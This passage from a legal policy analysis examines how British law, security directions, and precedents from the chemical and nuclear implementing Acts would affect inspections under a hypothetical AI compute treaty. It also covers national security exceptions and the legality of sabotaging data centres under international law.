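This power applies fairly well to a meter connected to the operator's systems, but less well to a visit to count chips, because the minister would have to explain how people walking past the servers threatened the systems inside them. The operator could challenge the direction in court on that ground, but would have less success arguing that the minister had ignored the treaty. In *Brind* (1991), the House of Lords refused to require a minister to exercise his discretion in line with the European Convention on Human Rights, which Parliament had not yet made part of British law.

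If the operator obeys, it has broken no British law, and it cannot breach a treaty it is not a party to. The United Kingdom is in breach because it promised access and then used its own power to prevent it. If the operator admits the team anyway, the inspection goes ahead, but the minister can fine the company up to £17 million or 10% of its turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of £2 billion, the maximum fine would be £200 million.

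The minister can cure the breach without Parliament by revoking or narrowing the direction. A revised direction might exclude the suspected inspector, or allow an escorted visit while British engineers examined the meter. The treaty's rules for managed access would determine whether the narrower direction complied. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology expects ministers to consider whether a direction would conflict with the recipient's regulatory duties before issuing it. The notes do not list treaty obligations among the factors to consider, but nothing in them would prevent a minister from weighing those too.

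An Act implementing the treaty would not necessarily solve the problem. Under clause 44 of the original Bill, a minister could notify a company that a direction conflicted with one of its regulatory duties, and the duty would not apply while the conflicting requirement remained. A later Act requiring operators to admit AI inspectors might create such a duty. Unless Parliament said otherwise, a minister could argue that clause 44 still allowed the government to suspend it.

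| What happens at Blyth | Operator's position in British law | The UK's position under the treaty | Who can cure the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Act or direction; operator refuses | Lawful | In breach | Operator, by agreeing; Parliament, by creating a right of entry |
| No Act; operator obeys a direction to refuse | Lawful | In breach | Minister |
| No Act; operator defies the direction | Unlawful; risks a fine | Access provided | No treaty breach to cure |
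| Act requires access, but a minister suspends the duty | Lawful to refuse | In breach | Minister |
| Act requires access and overrides directions; operator refuses | Unlawful | In breach unless officials secure entry | Police or courts |

As with the orders against suppliers, a minister could also forbid the operator to disclose the direction. The operator could be fined up to £10 million for disclosing it, and would be liable for a leak by an employee unless it had taken all reasonable steps to prevent the leak.

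The government could itself explain the refusal to the inspectors. The original Bill would let ministers share information obtained under Part 4 with an overseas public authority if this was necessary for national security. The definition of such an authority covers a body with national security functions in any country, which might include a treaty secretariat. The government's October commitment to share only with certain partner countries would make sharing with a secretariat harder.

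Once the minister revoked the direction, the operator would have to resume any suspended duty as soon as reasonably practicable. This would end the refusal, but evidence of a training run that lasted only hours might no longer be recoverable.

### How earlier treaties obtained a right of entry

Parliament dealt with this problem for the Chemical Weapons Convention by passing the Chemical Weapons Act in April 1996, about six weeks before the government ratified the convention. The Act requires companies to supply the information that Britain has to declare. When an inspection is due, a minister issues an authorisation for a specified area, which gives the inspectors the rights of entry and inspection set out in the convention's annex. An official escort accompanies them and can ask a police officer for help. Anyone who obstructs the inspection without a reasonable excuse commits an offence.

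The Act uses the annex's wording, so British law gives the inspectors the same access as the treaty does. The host's treaty right to cover sensitive equipment therefore also applies under the Act.

The Nuclear Safeguards Act 2000 did much the same for Britain's additional protocol with the International Atomic Energy Agency. It lets ministers require people to provide information, gives the agency's inspectors a right of access and restricts the disclosure of what officials learn. A company that carries out nuclear research without handling nuclear material may have to answer questions under the Act, even though it would not need a nuclear site licence. An AI statute would similarly have to cover laboratories too small to register with Ofcom.

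The United States ratified the chemical convention in April 1997 but did not pass its Implementation Act until October 1998, and inspections of commercial American plants began only in 2000. For about three years, the country was bound by the convention but not ready to carry out all of it. Britain avoided this by legislating before it ratified.

The American Act also has to comply with the constitution's protection against unreasonable searches. Officials ask a plant's owner for consent. If the owner refuses, they need a judge to issue an administrative warrant for a routine inspection, or a criminal warrant based on probable cause for a challenge inspection. A judge can therefore decide whether the United States keeps its promise to admit inspectors.

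Section 307 of the Act goes further by letting the president deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States if the president determines that the inspection may threaten national security interests. The convention has no matching exception. A refusal under section 307 would be lawful under US law but would breach the convention unless it fell within the convention's own limits on access. There seems to be no public record of a president using this power, but other governments have known about it since 1998. They can reasonably ask why they should give inspectors fuller access than the United States has guaranteed.

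### What an AI statute would need

The chemical and nuclear Acts provide most of a model, but AI inspections would need some additions. A British statute would probably have to include:

- a duty to report chips, for everyone who holds more than the treaty allows outside declared sites;
- a right of entry for authorised inspectors, with an official escort, and a right to leave agreed devices in place;
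- a rule that security directions and orders against suppliers may shape an inspection but not prevent it unless the government offers another way to answer the inspectors' question;
- protection for operators against claims by customers whose contracts forbid visitors;
- a disclosure gateway to the treaty body, and an offence of leaking what passes through it;
- a power to order an operator to stop a training run, if the treaty limits training.

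The rule on security directions would be the hardest to get through government, because ministers would have to give up part of a power they are only now acquiring. They might accept it more readily if they could postpone a visit for a day or two in an emergency. The treaty would then need a way to check what happened during the delay, such as sealed logs from a meter already on the site.

Other countries would each need their own laws. Scher and colleagues propose that police help look for undeclared chips, but in most democracies the police would need new legal powers to search a company's premises for lawfully bought computers. In the United States, officials might also have to obtain a warrant in advance for each declared site, because if a site refused entry, a forbidden run could finish before the court hearing ended.

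Parliament could also create some of these duties without a treaty. Stuart Harvey, chief executive of the data company Datactics, argued in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. A British regulator's inspectors could check that operators comply. Operators used to these inspections would have less to adapt to if foreign inspectors later joined, though the government would still have to agree to admit them.

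### National security exceptions

Governments will probably ask for a national security exception before signing an AI treaty, and the wording of that exception would largely determine how effective the treaty was. Some exceptions let a state decide for itself whether they apply, while others leave that decision to a court or another body.

In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the ICJ interpreted a friendship treaty that allowed measures "necessary" to protect a party's essential security interests. The court decided for itself what was necessary, and found that mining Nicaragua's ports was not. It contrasted the treaty's wording with the security exception in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which covers action that a state "considers necessary".

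A World Trade Organization panel examined the GATT wording in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019). Ukraine complained that Russia was restricting the passage of Ukrainian goods to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia claimed the exception for action taken in "time of war or other emergency in international relations" and argued that the panel had no power to question it. The United States, which was not a party to the dispute, also argued that such claims were beyond review.

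The panel disagreed. It decided for itself whether an emergency existed, and found that relations between Russia and Ukraine since 2014 amounted to one. It left Russia to define its essential security interests and judge what protected them, but required it to do so in good faith. This meant that Russia had to describe those interests clearly enough, and that its measures had to be a plausible way of protecting them. Russia met these conditions and won the case.

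The ruling would be of limited help to an AI treaty. A government that has classed its data centres as critical to national security can always give a plausible reason for keeping foreigners out of them. The constraint on Russia was the separate requirement of a war or emergency, which the panel could check. Under the same GATT article, a state can withhold any information whose disclosure it considers contrary to its essential security interests, even without a war or emergency. If an AI treaty copied that provision, every party could omit any site it liked from its declaration.

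A country that gave inspectors access to 19 of its 20 large campuses could still use the twentieth to train a model far above the limit. A general exception for critical infrastructure would be worse, because in Britain it would cover the whole data centre sector.

A state that is entitled to judge its own security interests can still owe others an explanation. In 2005 France refused to send Djibouti a judicial file, under a treaty that let it refuse if it considered its security or other essential interests at risk. The ICJ held in 2008 that France still had to act in good faith, and that it had breached the treaty by failing to give its reasons. An AI treaty could at least require a state that closes a data hall to inspection to say which hall, why and for how long. Other parties could then check that explanation against their own intelligence.

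Review by a tribunal can be slow and hard to enforce against powerful states. The panel in the Russian case reported two years after WTO members set it up, which is much too slow for a suspected training run. In December 2022, later panels rejected the American claim that national security justified tariffs on steel and aluminium, but the Biden administration said it would not remove the tariffs in response. A treaty could have technical experts rule within days on whether an alternative to access was adequate. They would not have to decide what a country's security required, which governments are least willing to let outsiders judge.

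The strongest argument for a broad exception is that the United States or China might otherwise stay out of the treaty. Arms-control treaties usually address this concern with a withdrawal clause instead. A party to the Chemical Weapons Convention can withdraw with 90 days' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and must say what those events are. Withdrawal is public, and the state loses its rights under the treaty. A state that quietly refuses inspection under a security exception keeps those rights while other parties go on admitting inspectors, so a withdrawal clause is less damaging than a broad exception.

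### Whether designation protects against sabotage

Calling data centres critical infrastructure also affects how other states are expected to treat them. In 2015, a United Nations group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for state behaviour in cyberspace. One is that a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that breaches its obligations under international law and intentionally damages another country's critical infrastructure or impairs the services that infrastructure provides to the public. The General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the group's report. In 2021, a later group added that each state determines which of its infrastructure is critical.

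Britain could therefore decide on its own to bring Blyth within the norm. An attack that wiped a training cluster would probably count as damage to critical infrastructure, but one that slowed a training run would be less likely to count, since a site that only trains models provides no service to the public.

The norm is not binding, and because it refers to obligations under international law, it mostly repeats existing prohibitions. A missile strike on a data centre would ordinarily violate the United Nations Charter's ban on the use of force, whether or not the building had been designated. Governments disagree about what the law forbids when a cyber attack does not amount to a use of force. Britain has argued since 2018 that no specific rule of sovereignty prohibits cyber operations that fall short of unlawful intervention. If a rival sabotaged a training run at Blyth without causing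 wider disruption, this view would make it harder for Britain to call the operation illegal.

States that favour deterrence by sabotage therefore face more of a political risk than a new legal one. An attacker that had endorsed the norm would have to explain why it did not apply, and allies might be more willing to join sanctions. That could discourage an open attack, but it would do less to discourage a covert one because nobody could prove who was responsible.

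A party to an AI treaty might also claim that sabotage was a lawful response to another party's breach. International law lets a wronged state take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make the other state comply. They must be proportionate, must not involve force and should be reversible where possible. If Britain refused an inspection visit, another party could probably suspend British inspectors' access to its own sites. Destroying thousands of chips over one refused visit would almost certainly be disproportionate.

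Parties could agree in advance to more than this, as they would under the "Protective Actions" in the draft by Scher and colleagues. A cyber operation that the host state had validly consented to would not violate international law, so it would fall outside the 2015 norm even if the target was critical infrastructure. Consent to bombing is more contentious, because lawyers disagree about whether a state can agree years ahead to the use of force on its own territory.

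Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to bring other AI developers into the agreement or suppress their work. The coalition could not rely on the treaty against a country that refused to join, because that country would not have consented to it. Refusing to sign is also not a breach that would justify countermeasures. The coalition would need authority from the United Nations Security Council or a credible claim of self-defence to lawfully destroy that country's data centres.
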